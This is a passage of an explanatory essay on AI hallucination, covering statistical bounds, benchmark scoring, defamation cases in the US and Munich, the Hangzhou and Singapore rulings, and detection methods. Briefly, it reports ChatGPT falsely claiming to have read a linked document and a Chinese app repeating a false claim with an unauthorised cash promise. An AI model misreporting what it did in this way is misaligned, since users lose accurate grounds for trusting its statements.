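Here s is the share of facts that appear once and N is the number of training examples. The bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.042, or about 15%, when s = 0.2, N = 10 million and δ = 0. It approaches 20% as N grows.

None of this depends on next-word prediction. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats that description as no more significant than saying that people speak one word at a time, and attributes the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of its training text. This is a better explanation than Behm's "word guessers", and it supports NIST's reference to the statistics of the training data. It also predicts that a pretrained model will err more on kinds of fact that its training text often mentions only once, which researchers can check.

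### What the theorems leave out

The bound applies to models that imitate their training text, including how often that text gives an answer. A developer can avoid the bound by making a model that imitates the text less closely. The paper's example is a program that answers from a database and a calculator and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but its δ is large because its output is very different from ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

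A chatbot that can answer only a fixed list of questions would have little commercial value. Other theorists have proved that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. Abstention therefore makes a model less useful, and a court would have to weigh that loss in deciding what a reasonable developer should do. But the theorems do not show that the error in *Walters* was unavoidable. ChatGPT had already been through post-training, and its first reply was the kind of abstention to which the bound does not apply.

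Another objection, made in *Innovation* (2026), is that Kalai and Vempala's original framework has no notion of truth apart from the training source. By its definition of hallucination, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one, but not when it repeats a Wikipedia error. A defamation court cannot use this definition, because it has to decide whether the statement about the plaintiff is false. The 2025 version improves on this by allowing any set of statements to count as errors, though its proofs still assume that the training text contains none.

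The birthday bound also has little bearing on facts that appear often. Calderon and colleagues found that a model can store such a fact and still fail to recall it. Kalai and colleagues have a separate category for models that handle a task badly, such as counting letters. When they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. Such errors depend on the model's design, and better models can remove them.

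### How scoring rewards a guess

Even if post-training can teach a model to abstain, chatbots still guess often. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60% sure of an answer therefore scores 0.6 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so its best strategy is always to guess.

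Now suppose a wrong answer costs three points. The expected score for the same guess is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

and abstaining, at 0, is better. In general, if the test should reward an answer only when the model is more than t sure, the penalty has to be t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75 this is 3. (The paper prints 2 for this case, which does not fit its own formula.) Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for each test to state the threshold, so that a model can adjust how cautious it is.

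"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential tests of language models. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, while the tenth, WildBench, gave some. This shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess. The paper did not measure how much of the guessing in current chatbots comes from that incentive, which would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

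Figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper show how much the scoring rule can matter. They come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini scores slightly higher than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it makes almost three times as many errors. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, o4-mini averages −2.01 and GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −0.56. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers. A model scores zero if it is wrong as often as it is right, and only three of the models in the first round scored above zero.

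The experiments by Kumaran and colleagues also showed that some models abstain much more readily than others, so the rate of error on questions a model can't answer varies widely between models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the errors are just part of the technology. Future plaintiffs could also point to something Walters did not have, such as a competitor's model, or the defendant's own newer one, that declines where the defendant's product guessed. The developer could reply that its customers wanted more answers or that the better method came too late, and a court would have to decide whether the choice was reasonable.

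This evidence doesn't contradict White's claim, because he said only that developers cannot prevent *every* error. To show negligence, a plaintiff wouldn't need to prove that they can, only that a reasonable precaution would have prevented this error.

### What a general warning tells the reader

Cason relied partly on OpenAI's warnings, both to show that a reasonable reader would have been sceptical and to show that the company had been careful. A warning that appears under every answer can correct a reader who thinks a chatbot is always right. But it cannot help anyone decide which answers to doubt. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are false. The warning accompanies all the false answers and all the true ones, so the chance that any given answer is false remains 10%. Suppose instead that a warning appears on 80% of false answers and 5% of true ones. When it appears, the chance that the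 answer is false is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

and the reader has a good reason to check that answer in particular.

Riehl got some warnings of this more useful kind. ChatGPT had responded that it could not open the link, and later that its knowledge ended in September 2021, before the complaint was filed. Cason cited both statements, so her finding about the reasonable reader does not rest on the general warnings alone. But ChatGPT also contradicted these warnings when it claimed to have read the document and later called it "a genuine legal complaint". OpenAI's expert counted such contradictions among the "red flags", according to the ABA Journal, but they could equally have persuaded a reader that the first warning was wrong.

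Riehl's testimony suggests that this happened, at least for a while. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quotes him as saying that he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point" and that he did not believe the statement about internet access. OpenAI had already argued that no reasonable user could have thought this, since Riehl had the real complaint and had asked only about that case. OpenAI's argument is stronger on the facts, but it depends on Riehl's unusual position. Someone who had never heard of the foundation would have had much less reason to doubt the story.

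Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who first admits that the story may not be true. The law does not normally excuse the gossip. Musser and colleagues cited a Georgia case in which a disclaimer did not cancel the plain meaning of an accusation. They argued that OpenAI should not be able to market ChatGPT as accurate while claiming that nobody could reasonably believe it. A court in Munich took the opposite view to Cason on such warnings. Goldman notes on his blog that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a claim, there is little point in bringing this sort of case.

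Cason's finding may also become harder to repeat. A 2026 article on the media law blog Inforrm argues that as people come to trust chatbots and use them at work, fewer will doubt the output, even with warnings. More accurate models could add to this problem, because a reader who has checked fifty answers and found no errors is less likely to check the next. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists harder cases that were already pending, including some where the user did not know about hallucinations or where a false statement reached millions of people.

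### Whose knowledge counts

To prove actual malice, Walters had to show what OpenAI knew. He argued that the company's repeated warnings to users showed it knew ChatGPT produced falsehoods. Cason required knowledge about the particular statement and, according to AEI, found that Walters had not shown that anybody at the company had "any way of knowing" it was likely to be wrong.

Judge Cason's finding resembles Judge Behm's claim that a chatbot has no way of knowing whether its sentences are true, but it concerns the people at OpenAI rather than the model. Experiments with probes are evidence against Behm's claim. Cason's finding would stand even if GPT-3.5 Turbo had computed a clear signal that the Walters story was invented, because nobody at OpenAI was reading its activations during Riehl's chat.

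OpenAI wanted a stricter rule that would require a plaintiff to identify specific individuals at the company who knew that the statement was probably false. It relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 Supreme Court case that established the actual malice standard. In that case, the Court said the necessary state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people at the newspaper responsible for the publication. Walters objected that in 1964 a person handled everything a newspaper printed. If no person writes or reads a chatbot's answers, the rule would protect the company however damaging those answers were.

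Musser and colleagues took a middle position, arguing that employees can be responsible for an output through earlier decisions about the product. One of their examples is based on an Australian mayor who threatened to sue because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had been convicted of bribery. OpenAI then filtered out the claim. They think a court should have found actual malice if OpenAI had refused to do so, despite knowing the claim was false and being able to block it, and the claim had appeared again. OpenAI's knowledge in this example comes from a complaint that someone at the company received, so it does not depend on any theory of what happens inside the model.

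Whether a model's internal signal could itself count as the company's knowledge is a harder question, but under the *Sullivan* standard a signal that no employee has read is very unlikely to be enough. The argument for counting it is that the company built the model, runs it and could read the signal. But the signal becomes informative only after someone has trained a probe to interpret it, and probes make many mistakes, especially on subjects unlike those they were trained on. Treating unread activations as knowledge would also mean attributing to the company something that no employee had ever thought.

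A company that does read the signal is in a different legal position. Suppose it runs a detector on every answer, the detector marks an accusation against a named person as probably false, and the product displays the accusation anyway. If employees chose to display flagged answers knowing how reliable the detector was, they would have been aware that such statements, including this one, were probably false. The closest precedent in the clinic's brief is *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which a newspaper declined to listen to tapes that could have disproved its story. The Supreme Court inferred that the newspaper intended to avoid the truth.

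This could discourage companies from running detectors at all, since the Court also said in *Harte-Hanks* that a failure to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice. Negligence law encourages their use, because a plaintiff who is not a public figure could argue that a reasonable developer would have used a detector as a precaution. That plaintiff would need an expert to show that a detector existed, worked on this kind of statement, and would have caught the error.

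## The Munich ruling on false statements in Google's AI Overviews

On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop displaying false statements about two publishers in its AI Overviews. A language model writes these overviews from web pages that a search has found, whereas the chatbot in the Walters case did not draw on the internet. Google displays the overviews above its ordinary results, with links to some of those pages.

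One of the publishers runs Verlagshaus24, an online shop for the books and magazines of 12 publishing brands. The other, its subsidiary, publishes mainly on technology and history under the name GeraMond. In January 2026 someone searched for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed the supposed methods, such as luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, and ended with advice for victims. Six days later a second search produced a similar text, which added that the shop billed people on the basis of phone calls that never took place.

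Both overviews connected the publishers with other companies. A sworn statement from the German booksellers' association showed no such connection existed, and none of the linked pages suggested one. The first source listed, a law firm's warning about a different business, did not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they resubmitted theirs through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the "dubious" company.

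### Whose statement it was

German law distinguishes a direct infringer, who causes harm through their own conduct, from an indirect one, who contributes to someone else's. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice treated search engines as indirect infringers. It reasoned that the internet would be unusable without them and that they cannot check every page they list. A search company therefore has to act only when someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google asked for the same treatment for AI Overviews, arguing that it only displays other people's information automatically, and that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly.

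The Munich judges disagreed. They treated the overviews as new statements by Google, mainly because the overviews contained claims found in none of the search results. The overviews also included the answer "Yes" and arranged the material under headings, such as "Typical Scams", that were not on the linked pages. If the overviews did not count as Google's statements, the victims would have nobody to sue for the invented connection, because no website contained it. The judges added that people can use the internet perfectly well without AI summaries, and that Google can check a summary against its source pages without contacting their authors.

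To address the point that users could check the links, the judges borrowed a rule from press law. A newspaper is responsible for a headline that makes sense on its own, even though readers could learn more from the article inside. The overviews were also complete statements, and in the judges' view contained no hint that they might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

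The publishers sought an injunction, not damages, and according to the official German text, LG München I (2026), liability for an injunction does not depend on fault. Unlike Walters, they therefore did not have to show what a careful developer would have done, and it did not matter whether hallucinations are inevitable. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the injunction.

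Google submitted customer reviews complaining of undelivered subscriptions, unjustified payment reminders and poor service, and the judges accepted that some of the overviews' claims might have come from such reviews. The judges still banned those claims. Google had put them in its own words, and because they damaged the publishers' reputation, it had to prove that they were true, which it could not do with anonymous reviews.

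After the ruling, Google said that overviews "are designed to reflect the information that exists on the web", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). This is a fair description of a claim taken from a review, but not of the link between the publishers and the other companies, if no page had made that link.

### From search to answer

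Many people expect retrieval to cure hallucination, since a model that can read the facts should not have to guess them. Retrieval does help, as GPT-4's improved accuracy in the test cited by Lin suggests. But it adds steps, and each can go wrong. Products differ, and the judgment does not describe Google's software in detail, but a typical system works like this:

1. Software turns the user's words into a search and ranks pages by how well they match. The top page may be false, out of date or about something else. If no suitable page exists, the search may still return the nearest match.
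2. The software picks passages from these pages and puts them into the prompt. A passage can lose the heading that named the company it describes.
3. The model writes an answer. It may misread a passage, attribute one company's conduct to another, or follow what it learned in training instead of the page.
4. The software attaches links. A link may lead to a page on the right subject that does not support the sentence next to it.

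The system most likely merged the publishers with another business. The judges found that the accusation about phone calls clearly came from the law firm's article, which was about somebody else. The search term probably contributed. A search for a company's name plus "scam" favours pages about scams, and if none of them is about that company, the best matches will be about others. The model's prompt was then full of fraud warnings, alongside a question about one company. It should have answered that the pages did not connect that company to fraud.

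*Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a commentary by the law firm TCI Law, explains the error differently. TCI Law writes that a language model has "memorized" how likely one word is to follow another, and that it assembles text from unrelated fragments without checking the result. This is close to the folk theories in the American rulings. It leaves out retrieval, although the false accusation about phone calls came from a page that the search had found. Someone relying on this explanation might try to improve the model when the fault lay in which page the software gave it, or in how the system matched the page to the company.

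The judges thought that Google could check an overview by comparing it with its sources. How much this would achieve depends on where the error arose, as some invented examples show:

| Error | Example | Would a comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The page is false | A review wrongly accuses a shop of ignoring letters, and the overview repeats it | No |
| The model misreads the page | The page reports that a court cleared the shop, and the overview reports a conviction | Yes |
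| The system merges two companies | The page describes another firm's subscription trap, and the overview attributes it to the shop | Yes |
| Learned facts override the page | The page names the shop's new owner, and the overview names the old one | Yes |

After a complaint, a person could make this comparison in a few minutes, since it involves one short text and a handful of links. Checking every overview before anyone sees it is much harder, because only software could do it, and that software would make mistakes too. The judges considered limiting the duty to cases where someone had complained, but left the question open because the publishers in this case had done so. They rejected limiting it to obvious violations. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests that the scope of the duty may matter more to search companies than whose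 statement an overview is.

### When learned facts override the page

A model can contradict a correct page in its prompt. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) looked for the cause inside Llama-2-7B, using RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked the hallucinations. It considered only cases where the supplied text was accurate and relevant.

They measured how much each answer drew on the supplied text and how much on what the model had learned. The attention components in this model consist of 1,024 smaller units called heads, each of which picks out earlier tokens to draw on. For each head, the researchers took the 10% of tokens in the supplied text that it attended to most and averaged their activations in the last layer. They then compared this average, e, with the activations x at the token the model was writing:

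context score = (e · x) / (|e| |x|)

Here |e| and |x| are the lengths of the arrows that the two lists represent. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, if e = (3, 4), then x = (4, 3) gives 24/25 = 0.96, and x = (4, −3) gives 0.

The other measure, the knowledge score, applies to the feed-forward components, which supply learned associations. The researchers converted the activations just before and just after each component into next-word probabilities. A large change in the probabilities meant that the component had added a lot of learned material.

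In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, the average context score was lower for hallucinated answers than for truthful ones. The knowledge score was higher for hallucinated answers, especially in the later layers. The heads had usually attended to the right part of the text, but the model lost the information while writing the answer.

To test whether these components matter, Sun and colleagues disturbed the heads that copy information from the text and, separately, amplified the late feed-forward components. Both changes made it harder for the model to produce truthful answers, and had a much larger effect than the same changes to other components. This shows that correct answers depend on the balance between the two, but it is less direct evidence that an imbalance causes hallucinations in an unmodified model. The researchers also strengthened the copying heads and weakened the feed-forward components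 whenever an answer seemed to be going wrong. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful.

They then combined the measures into a detector:

hallucination score = α × knowledge score − β × context score

The constants α and β are positive, so the score rises when the model relies more on what it learned and less on the page. Suppose both are 1. An answer with a knowledge score of 0.2 and a context score of 0.7 gets −0.5, and one with 0.5 and 0.4 gets 0.1, which makes it more suspect. Sun and colleagues compared a version of this detector, which works on passages instead of single tokens, with the probe of Azaria and Mitchell. Dolly is a second collection of answers based on accurate text. The figures are AUCs:

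| Model | RAGTruth, probe | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | Dolly, probe | Dolly, ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The new detector is only slightly better on RAGTruth, but on Dolly it still works fairly well while the probe is close to guessing. This suggests that when a model answers from a document, it helps to check where the answer came from as well as whether the activations look "true". A successor, *SEReDeEP* (2025), adds semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about the meaning of a model's answer rather than its exact wording. All the models in the table are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how often Google's model ignores a page.

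These results also explain the Munich error less well than one might expect. The page listed first was not about the publishers, and the model may have followed it closely but applied it to the wrong company. That would be a failure to tell two companies apart, which is a separate problem from relying on memory over the page. The context score could then be high, and a detector of this kind could miss the error.

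### Error rates with sources

Legal research tools were an early test of whether giving a model sources prevents hallucination, because their makers had advertised that it does. LexisNexis, for instance, had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4 without these legal databases hallucinated more often. The tools have since changed, so these rates should not be applied to current versions, but they show that a good database does not by itself prevent hallucination.

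In a more recent test, the AI company Oumi analysed AI Overviews themselves for the New York Times, when they ran on Google's Gemini 3 model. The Decoder reports that 91% of the answers were correct, but the linked pages did not support 56% of those. This test used different questions from the legal one, so the difference between its 9% error rate and the legal test's 17% does not measure progress.

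The second figure complicates the judges' suggestion that Google compare its overviews with their sources. If 91% of answers are correct and 56% of those lack support, then

0.91 × 0.56 = 0.51

so about half of all answers are correct but unsupported. Even if every wrong answer also lacked support, the unsupported answers would make up 60% of the total, and 0.51/0.60, or 85%, of them would be correct. The absence of a claim from the linked pages is therefore weak evidence that it is false. It shows only that the reader cannot confirm it there. If Google displayed nothing that the linked pages did not support, it would lose about half of its answers, most of them right.

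A false accusation does much more harm than a missing answer about the height of a mountain. TCI Law considers having the AI refuse to make any negative statement about a person or company, but objects that this would fail users who ask whether a suspicious email is a fraud. It seems possible to use a narrower rule and display an accusation against a named company only if a linked page names that company and makes the accusation. This would have blocked the claimed connection between the publishers and the other firms, though not a claim copied from an unfair review.

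### How the overview reads to a user

The judges' description fits the mechanism reasonably well. A model writes new text even when it summarises a page accurately, so "own words" applies to overviews in general. The judges were also right that the system can combine several pages into a claim found in none of them. They were less careful when they wrote that only Google has influence over the AI and its algorithms. Google controls the software, but people who write web pages also influence its output, as happened with the law firm's article.

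The judges treated the phrase about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects strongly, but they gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because the opinion was "the result of an algorithm" and not anybody's conviction. They were asking about the convictions of the people behind the statement, so their reasoning doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. The decisive reason, however, was that the opinion rested on a false claim about a connection with the other companies.

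The outcome depends mainly on how readers would understand the overviews. Under the test the court applied, a company adopts content as its own if a reasonable average user would think the company has taken responsibility for it. The judges decided this from the wording and layout of the overviews. They had to read the linked pages to establish that those pages did not mention a connection, but they did not have to examine the model. They could have reached the same result if a Google employee had written the text. In the same court's ruling on memorised song lyrics, however, what a model stores did matter.

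On 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court Berlin II rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results. The case concerned perfumes that imitate well-known scents, according to kanzlei.biz's *LG Berlin II*. Grünecker reports that the Berlin judges thought users understand such results as summaries of other people's websites, and so did not treat them as the search company's own commercial communication. The law was different, and a trademark claim does not raise the question of an invented accusation, but the two courts disagreed about how people understand the same kind of technology. Surveys of users might resolve that disagreement, though more research on activations would not. The Decoder mentions studies in which people almost never clicked on an overview's sources, which favours the Munich view.

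Changing how overviews are presented could therefore matter more than changing the model. TCI Law notes that overviews now end with a line in small grey type about possible mistakes, and that the judgment does not make clear whether the line was there in January. It suggests a prominent notice at the top. Such a notice might weaken the finding that the text contained no sign of unreliability, much as warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*. Google could still be liable, because the judges also held that a company remains liable for a statement even if readers could disprove it with more research.

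*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the ruling is preliminary and was not final when Google announced that it would appeal. In The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*, a Google spokesperson describes the errors as "specific and narrow" and unrelated to how overviews generally display web content. No court had reported a decision on an appeal by early December 2026. Other courts may also limit the ruling's effect by finding that an overview is accurate, as a Frankfurt court did in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the Frankfurt judges accepted that a false overview could be unlawful but dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false.

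## The Hangzhou ruling and the Singapore guide on whether answers can be checked

The Munich judges thought that Google could check an AI Overview against its source pages. Five months earlier, a court in Hangzhou, China, had held that a company did not have to check its chatbot's answers for accuracy, partly because the technology did not allow it. Singapore's courts leave the checking to the people who use a chatbot's answers, and tell them not to rely on another AI tool to do it. The Hangzhou ruling and the Singapore guide both include a claim about what checks can achieve, and researchers have tested many of those checks.

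### A campus that did not exist

In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a chatbot app about applying to a university. The app described a campus that the university does not have, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. When he objected, the app generated text that repeated the claim and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if the information was wrong. Its replies acknowledged the mistake only after he gave it the university's admissions information. He sued in the Hangzhou Internet Court, as the app had suggested, for 9,999 yuan.

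The court dismissed the claim and announced the result on 29 December 2025. It had not published the judgment by February 2026, when lawyers from King & Wood Mallesons explained the reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

The promise of money did not bind the company, because under Chinese law only people and organisations can make binding declarations, and the company had not used the app to convey such an offer. The court added that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise, because a model's outputs are uncertain and probabilistic. This last reason adds little, since a company would hardly owe 100,000 yuan just because its software produced the same unauthorised promise every time.

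The court then treated the app as a service, not a product, so Liang had to show that the company was at fault. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in Zhejiang province's legal newspaper, 浙江法治报, lists the court's four reasons. A general chatbot has no specific use for which anyone could set a workable quality standard. What it generates is not usually highly dangerous. Providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control what it generates. And liability without fault might hold back the industry.

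To decide whether the company was at fault, the court set out three duties. A provider must strictly review its output for content that the law prohibits. It must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them again at the time if a question affects someone's safety or other major interests. It must also use industry-standard technical measures to make answers more accurate. But it does not have to review every answer for accuracy, which in CTILS's account would "exceed its current technical feasibility". The court called the framework adjustable, so the duties can grow as the technology develops. They are already stricter for services such as healthcare and counselling.

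The court found that the company had done enough by displaying warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and next to the chat, and by using retrieval. Liang also had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or that the error had affected his decision, so he would probably have lost even if checking every answer were easy.

### What the court assumed about control

Kalai and colleagues' proofs leave room for a chatbot that avoids errors by abstaining, so they do not support the common belief that errors are unavoidable as long as models work by predicting tokens. An unnamed industry insider made that claim to a reporter, according to a later article in the same newspaper, 浙江法治报 (2026).

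The court's own claim about control is more careful, but it merges foreseeing each answer with controlling how answers are produced. A provider cannot foresee each answer, but it does control how the software samples words, when the product searches for documents, and how readily the model declines to answer. OpenAI's figures on how often two of its models abstained show how much such choices can matter.

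The number of answers cannot be the whole obstacle either, because the court expects providers to review the same output for prohibited content. Software can often recognise a threat or an obscene passage from the text alone, but a sentence about an invented campus looks just like one about a real campus. To find the error, a provider has to check the claim against sources outside the model or look for some sign of the error inside it.

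### Singapore's rule and the fictitious case

The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Guide on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools by Court Users* (2024) has applied in all the country's courts since 1 October 2024. It lets people use generative AI to prepare court documents but makes them fully responsible for the content. The guide compares the technology to a much more advanced version of a phone's predictive text. It says that chatbots predict words based on what they have learned and "cannot tell if the generated answer is factually accurate".

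Like Judge Behm's similar claim, this is too broad, because probes can read some information about truth from a model's activations. The claim is a folk theory, since the guide cites no test of it. To the court's credit, it advises readers to do their own research into how the tools work.

The Singapore guide's practical instructions are stricter than the English ones. Users must check against a source known to be reliable that every case exists, that it supports the point and that any quotation is accurate. For people without a lawyer, the guide lists the courts' free judgments page and the official statutes site. Asking the same AI tool or a different one to confirm the material is "not sufficient verification".

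An assistant registrar of the High Court applied these instructions a year later in *Tajudin bin Gulam Rasul and another v Suriaya bte Haja Mohideen* (Tan, 2025). The claimants had won a default judgment, and the defendant wanted it set aside. The claimants' lawyer expected her to argue that the claim involved illegal moneylending, so he cited a case holding that occasional loans between acquaintances do not count as moneylending. The defendant's lawyer could not find the case.

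The claimants' lawyer replaced it with a real case and told the court that he was correcting typographical errors. He later called the missing case a "placeholder". He admitted only under questioning that it did not exist, and then that a junior colleague had probably used an AI app. Tan ordered him to pay the defendant $800 personally.

Tan's paraphrase of the guide, that language models are unable to discern facts, is slightly stronger than the original wording. The order does not depend on either version. Lawyers in Singapore already had to give the court a copy of every case they cited, and this lawyer would have discovered the problem if he had tried to do so.

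The fake citation could also have passed some checks. The case's name was invented, but its citation number belonged to a real, unrelated case, so a lawyer who checked only that the number existed would have missed the error. The legal point was correct, and so well established that Tan called it trite. A lawyer who asked a second chatbot whether occasional loans count as moneylending might therefore have received a correct answer and kept the fake citation. A simple search of LawNet, a Singapore legal database, would have exposed it.

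### Asking the same model again

The easiest check is to repeat the question. In the same chat, the model's input includes its earlier answer, so the second answer is not independent. This may be why Liang's objections produced only more confirmation. A new chat is a better test. When Riehl and Walters re-entered Riehl's questions the next day, ChatGPT did not reproduce the embezzlement story.

Semantic entropy turns this into a measurement. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues introduced it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024). The software samples several answers to one question and groups those that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If p is the share of answers in each group, then

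semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose a lawyer asks a language model ten times which case decided a point. If all ten answers name the same case, the entropy is 0. If five name one case, three another and two a third, it is 1.03. If all ten name different cases, it is 2.30, and the model is very probably making them up.

The method cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. The model could answer that Obama was born in Chicago in all ten samples, because the two are strongly associated, and the entropy would be 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only arbitrary errors. It also takes several times as much computation, since the provider has to generate ten answers to show one.

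*When Answers Stray from Questions* (Yao, Feng and Xia, 2026) reports that a successor to semantic entropy that compares ten samples had an AUC of 0.81 on biomedical questions with Qwen3-30B, an open Chinese model. Having the model judge whether its own answer was false scored 0.79. On the TriviaQA quiz questions, self-judgement scored 0.81 and comparing samples scored 0.68. A model's judgement of its own answer is therefore informative, contrary to the guide's explanation. The guide's instruction is still sound, because a check with an AUC of 0.8 misses many errors and a lawyer has to get every citation right.

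### A second model, with and without a database

A second model helps check an answer if it makes different mistakes from the first. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

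An invented example shows how this affects a second opinion. Two models each get 20% of a set of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%. Both are right on 64%, so when they agree, they are wrong only 2% of the time. If they instead tend to fail on the same questions, both might be wrong on 12% and give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, or 7.2% of all the questions. Both are then right on 72%, so when they agree, they are wrong 9% of the time.

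An answer that two models agree on is still less likely to be wrong than an answer from one model with a 20% error rate, but agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. These figures also assume that each model answers separately. If a user pastes in the first chatbot's answer and asks whether it is correct, the second model may agree because the claim is plausible. But two models are unlikely to invent the same fictitious case by chance, so questioning them separately should expose many fake citations.

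Giving a model access to a database changes the check more than switching models does. A model that searches LawNet can link to the judgment or report that it found nothing. It can also misread what it finds, and the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still hallucinated despite their good databases. The guide seems to allow a lawyer to use the model to find a judgment and then read the judgment itself. A lawyer who accepts the model's summary instead has broken the rule.

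Singapore's rule therefore makes sense even though its explanation is overstated. Looking up a case takes a minute or two and almost settles whether it exists, so there is little reason to accept a less reliable check. The argument is weaker for claims that no single database can settle, such as whether any court has ever decided a point, because a second model with good search tools might find cases that a person would miss.

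### Detectors that read the activations

Unlike a lawyer or a customer, a provider can read the model's activations while it answers. This would avoid both sampling ten times and running a search for every sentence.

Some detectors work while the model is writing. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues built one in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They used a model with web search to label invented names, dates and citations in long answers, then trained probes to flag such items token by token. For Llama-3.3-70B, their detector reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. It looks well suited to catching a fictitious case like the one in *Tajudin*, but it is less suited to catching a misdescribed holding from a real case, as in *Jarrus*, because the names and dates in the sentence may all be real.

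In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), Kossen, Han and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations for a single answer, whether further samples would disagree with it. This avoids nearly all the extra computation needed to generate several answers, and the probes worked better on new kinds of question than probes trained directly on right and wrong answers. Like semantic entropy, they are likely to miss errors that a model makes consistently.

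New topics are a serious problem for a general chatbot, which people can ask about anything. Yao and colleagues suspected that older probes partly learn the topic of a question, so they tried to remove it. They take the activations at the end of the question, q, and at the end of the answer, a, and calculate

v = a − ((a · q) / |q|²) q

This subtracts the part of the answer's activations that points in the same direction as the question's. If q = (2, 0) and a = (3, 1), then a · q = 6 and |q|² = 4, so v = (3, 1) − 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 1). The researchers compared quiz and encyclopedia questions with biomedical ones in two of the models. The part they subtract changed most between the two kinds of question, and the part they keep changed least, which supports their idea.

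They trained detectors on general questions and tested them on biomedical ones. The table gives the detectors' AUCs and those of two methods that need no training on labelled answers. The "older probe" is Azaria and Mitchell's. The last column shows the best version of the new detector after training on biomedical questions.

| Model | Model judges its own answer | Ten samples compared | Older probe, new topic | New detector, new topic | New detector, trained on the topic |
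|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

On a new topic, the older probe's performance falls close to guessing, while the new detector's drops much less. Yao and colleagues emphasise this gain, but it is less impressive when compared with the first two columns. On an unfamiliar topic, comparing ten samples does slightly better than the new detector for all four models, and the model's own judgement also does slightly better for the two Qwen models. The new detector's advantage there is mainly that it takes less than 2% of the computation needed to generate the answer.

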